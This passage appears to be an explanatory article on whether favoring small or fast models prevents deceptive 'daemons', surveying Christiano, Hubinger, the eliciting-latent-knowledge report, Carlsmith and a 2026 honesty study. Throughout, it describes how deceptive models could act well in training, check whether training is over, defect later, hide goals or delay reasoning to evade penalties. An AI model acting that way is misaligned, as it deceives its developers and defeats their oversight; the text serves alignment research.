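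Stored answers do much better on this measure. A circuit can hold a 100-bit passcode with at most about 100 gates, whereas a search that starts with 40 bits of advice needs around 2^60 gates. Gaussian elimination also loses its advantage, because solving one particular system of 1,000 equations takes about a billion gates, while storing the answer takes at most 1,000. This supports Demski's view that daemons are harder to rule out under the speed prior.

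However, a circuit that has to solve any system it receives can't store every answer, because there are about 2^1,000,000 possible systems, so elimination is again the better method. Most of the later arguments are about tasks of this kind.

### Can the smallest circuit be a daemon?

Christiano asked this question in May 2018, in *Open question*, and suspected that the answer was no. A daemon must work out whether predicting well serves its goals. Replacing the gates that do this reasoning with their conclusion, "yes", gives a smaller circuit that can never decide to stop predicting well.

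He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, since almost every realistic learning method strongly favors simplicity. He chose it because people have unusually good intuitions about it, and he hoped the concepts needed to answer it would help with more important problems.

The natural way to prove the claim is to describe a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit. But a daemon might be cryptographically obfuscated, with its reasoning about whether to predict well so entangled with its predictions that no efficient procedure can separate them. One commenter objected that the procedure doesn't have to be efficient, because the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. The objection is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim. Known obfuscation methods also make circuits much larger, so an obfuscated daemon is less likely to be the smallest circuit, although the smallest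 circuit could be just as tangled because tangling makes it smaller.

Some problems also require simulating agents. For example, a circuit might have to take any computer program as input and output the program's first thousand steps. Given a program that simulates a person, even the smallest such circuit simulates a person. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude problems like this.

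Wei Dai raised a more damaging case, in which a circuit must do as well as humans at passing on their genes in some range of environments. Reasoning from "maximize reproduction" to "eat this" takes gates, so a smaller circuit would aim directly at food and allies. The pressure to be small would thus produce a daemon that goes on pursuing them in other environments, where they might no longer help.

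Christiano accepted the point, which led him to distinguish upstream daemons from downstream ones, which perform well as a means to something else. Dai's circuit is an upstream daemon. It doesn't reason about whether to perform well, so there is no such reasoning to cut out, and Christiano's intuition is plausible only for downstream daemons. He thought wider testing was the natural remedy for upstream daemons, but a downstream daemon can recognize a test and pass it. He added that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they grow more capable, and that it is hard to be so pessimistic about testing if they never become downstream.

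### Hubinger's reduction

Evan Hubinger wrote about deceptive models in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), which came out of research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. A deceptive model behaves as intended during training for instrumental reasons and may behave otherwise later. Such a model spends time checking whether training is over, but Hubinger argued that the fastest model can still be deceptive if the fastest way to handle many different tasks is to learn each one on the spot.

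His argument has four steps:

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as "classify this image according to these examples". Assume that the smallest circuit reaching some average score on the set works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Merge the tasks into one. Each run starts in a random state from one of the original tasks, keeps that task's actions and rewards, and never crosses into another.
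4. A circuit's expected score on the merged task equals its average score on the set. The smallest circuit for the set is therefore also the smallest for the merged task, and it runs a deceptive policy whenever it starts in the bad part.

Only the last two steps of Hubinger's argument are mathematical. He proved that if a set of tasks can have a deceptive minimal circuit, then a single task can too. The converse is trivial, since a single task is a set with one member, so asking whether a single task can have one is equivalent to asking whether a set can. Both questions are open. A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property, and that it doesn't use the assumption about searching either. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than his use of it, and said the details about search were there to make the assumptions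 plausible.

He makes the second assumption because the fastest search returns a model that is easy to find, which is likely to be one with a short description, rather than the fastest model. A steep penalty on computation may thus select a circuit whose own search favors simplicity, and the worry about malign priors began with short programs that have plenty of computing power.

The circuit in this argument searches for a policy that solves the task, and on some input the easiest policy to find is deceptive. The circuit itself has no hidden goals. In 2021 Christiano called the argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question.

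### Learning or stored heuristics

A commenter doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning because they can't write down an image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know. If minimizing computation removes deceptive reasoning, it should also remove the search and leave only the policy that the search would find. A circuit that handles several tasks could identify the current task and run the policy stored for it.

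Hubinger replied that storage grows with the number of tasks, while one learning algorithm can serve them all. In an invented example, a learner takes 10^15 gates and each stored policy takes a million. Learning then takes fewer gates than storage once there are more than a billion tasks, unless the policies have enough in common to share gates.

He also gave the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads toward its lowest value. No table can list the minimum of every such function. Even if a table covered only a large finite collection, finding the right entry would take computation. Hubinger said he would be surprised if something like gradient descent were not the fastest method.

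The commenter conceded that a table would not work, but still expected good heuristics that solve the problem directly to beat learning. The convex example doesn't settle this. Like Gaussian elimination, it shows that a short procedure can replace an enormous table, but its output is a point rather than a policy that could be deceptive. Hubinger needs a task where searching for a policy takes less computation than any other method, and where the resulting policy has its own goals.

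### Making inner searches inherit the penalty

If the inner search also looked for minimal circuits, the reduction would no longer support its conclusion. Hubinger called the problem of ensuring this "forwarding the guarantee" and left it open. Solving it would require a training objective that leads a model to apply the same objective in any search it performs.

In 2021, Christiano sketched a way to discourage a safely found model from running unsafe searches of its own. Suppose a safe kind of search, which penalizes computation heavily and never yields a deceptive model, works as well as the alternatives. A model found this way might still run an unsafe search inside itself, find a second model that fits some small training set, and use that model to forecast something decades away. Human evaluators can't check the forecast, so they can only ask how the model arrived at it. If they understand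 the case for safe search, they will trust a forecast more when it comes from a safely found model. Rewarding forecasts by this standard pushes the outer model to search safely too.

This moves much of the burden onto the evaluator, who has to know which search the model ran. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether a speed penalty could work recursively, but he didn't want Hubinger's counterexample to put people off the idea.

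### Honest answers that take less computation

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Xu considered a related use of the penalty in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. A second model, the reporter, answers questions about what the predictor knows. Two kinds of reporter do equally well in training. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the answer a person watching the video would believe, so if a thief fakes the picture, it answers that the diamond is still there.

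The simulator has to run an entire model of human reasoning to answer even one question, while the translator may only need to look something up, so penalizing computation should favor honesty. But translation takes more computation as the predictor gets larger. If the predictor's model of the world has 10^13 parts, finding the diamond among them could take more computation than simulating a person.

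The translator's one lasting advantage is that it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. A human simulator has to start again from the video, and on hard questions more computation could always improve its answers. This advantage only helps if the training questions are hard enough that the simulator can't get them all right with little computation. The three thought a clever choice of training data might achieve this, and that this counterexample left "much more hope" than the others they had found.

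They also suggested comparing the reporter's answers across many inputs. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent over a huge number of possible situations, so honesty might require the least computation. However, they suspected that some way of cheating would always exist, and that it might not get harder as the predictor grew.

### The debate of 2022

Hubinger was more skeptical. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), he grants that a deceptive model has an extra step, since it must work out that pursuing the intended goal is currently the right strategy. But a model with memory can store that conclusion and look it up, so the only remaining penalty is the time the lookup takes.

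Penalizing time too heavily also leads to programs that memorize. Hubinger's example is a simulation of balls bouncing in a box. If the balls mostly hit their neighbors during training, the fastest program checks only neighboring pairs, and it fails once the balls mix. More varied training data would help, as would a prior that also favors short programs. But such a prior requires someone to choose how to weigh length against time, and a bad choice could bring deception back. Circuit size avoids this choice because the number of gates already reflects both, though Hubinger saw no particular reason to think the resulting balance is right or wrong.

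He also cited double descent, the finding that test error can peak when a network is barely large enough to fit its training data and fall again as the network grows. The smallest network that fits would be at that peak. A commenter answered that these experiments vary a network's width, which hardly changes how many sequential steps it takes. Hubinger had suggested penalizing depth instead. Overall, he thought favoring speed probably increases safety but may make the resulting systems less competitive.

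An anonymous post of April 2022, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, defends a mixed penalty by comparing three programs:

| Program | What it stores | What it works out on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | a good proxy for the intended goal | nothing extra |
| Deceptive, with a check | the same proxy, another goal and a test for deployment | whether training is over |
| Deceptive, with a simple goal | a very simple goal | why it should perform well, and what the task rewards |

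The honest program is both shorter and faster than the one with a check, so no weighting of length against time favors that kind of deception. The program with a simple goal is shorter than the honest one but slower. The post's author guessed that storing a fact usually incurs a smaller penalty than working it out again, because working it out means considering wrong candidates.

Whether that guess is enough depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the honest program's goal takes 1,000 more bits to store, and the deceptive program takes twice as long because it has to reason its way to the same behavior. Under Demski's speed prior, the deceptive program saves 1,000 bits on storage and loses one for the extra time. It would have to run 2^1000 times as long as the honest program for their total penalties to be equal. If the penalty instead counts gates, and the shared part of the computation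 takes a million, the honest program adds about a thousand gates and the deceptive one adds another million, so this penalty favors the honest one. The 2022 argument therefore gives little support to the speed prior in Demski's form.

The post proposes giving a network very few passes per action at first and adding more only until it performs well. The honest program should then succeed before the slower deceptive one can. The method gives no protection if a network acquires the wrong goal early in training and later learns to hide it. Memory that persists between tasks also weakens the penalty, because the network can spread its planning over many tasks.

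In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (July 2022), Paul Colognese pointed out another gap. A cap on computation leaves spare capacity on easy tasks, which a deceptive program can use without penalty. He preferred to penalize average computation, for example by attaching an output layer to each hidden layer of a network and rewarding early answers. But a model that is already deceptive could delay a key step to get more time to think.

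### How much carries over to trained networks

Standard training does not select for small circuits, because the designers fix the size of the network and leaving some of its computation unused brings no advantage. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to make the best use of that fixed size.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, published in August 2022, uses this to argue against Hubinger's first assumption. If a network has perhaps 50 sequential steps for each output, evaluating many candidates uses up computation that could go into a better policy. Training should then favor a collection of heuristics, except in cases such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. The post's author added that Hubinger was asking about the worst case, while this argument is about typical cases.

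The researcher John Wentworth objected that this meaning of "search" is too narrow. He uses the word for any general method of problem solving, and capable methods examine few candidates directly. A network could search in this sense within a small budget. The step limit also applies to a single pass through the network, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning before answering makes many passes.

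The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the trade-off between speed and simplicity in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He imagined a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to play along with training takes at least ten steps, deception takes about 0.1% of the computation. A simpler goal might save at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. He concluded that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, but that both effects could easily be too small to matter given the noise in training.

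A model could avoid repeating the decision by storing the conclusion "do well in training". Carlsmith noted that gradient descent might then keep that conclusion and discard the goals that led to it. This would be Christiano's shortcut to "yes", carried out by training. The answer to whether it is safe to defect is harder to store, because it can change. Checking it also takes more computation when humans monitor the model closely and set traps for it.

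In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) did vary how long models reason. They gave models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families dilemmas in which honesty had a drawback, such as losing a raise by admitting that a teammate did the work. The models answered either at once or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. Without reasoning they favored the honest option about 80% of the time, and longer reasoning generally made them more honest.

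This is evidence against the simple rule that less computation means less deception. But Yuan and colleagues measured what models recommend in a dilemma, not whether they hide goals from their developers. They also varied computation in models that were already trained, whereas a speed prior affects which model training produces. A direct test would train models under different penalties on computation and compare how often the resulting models are deceptive.
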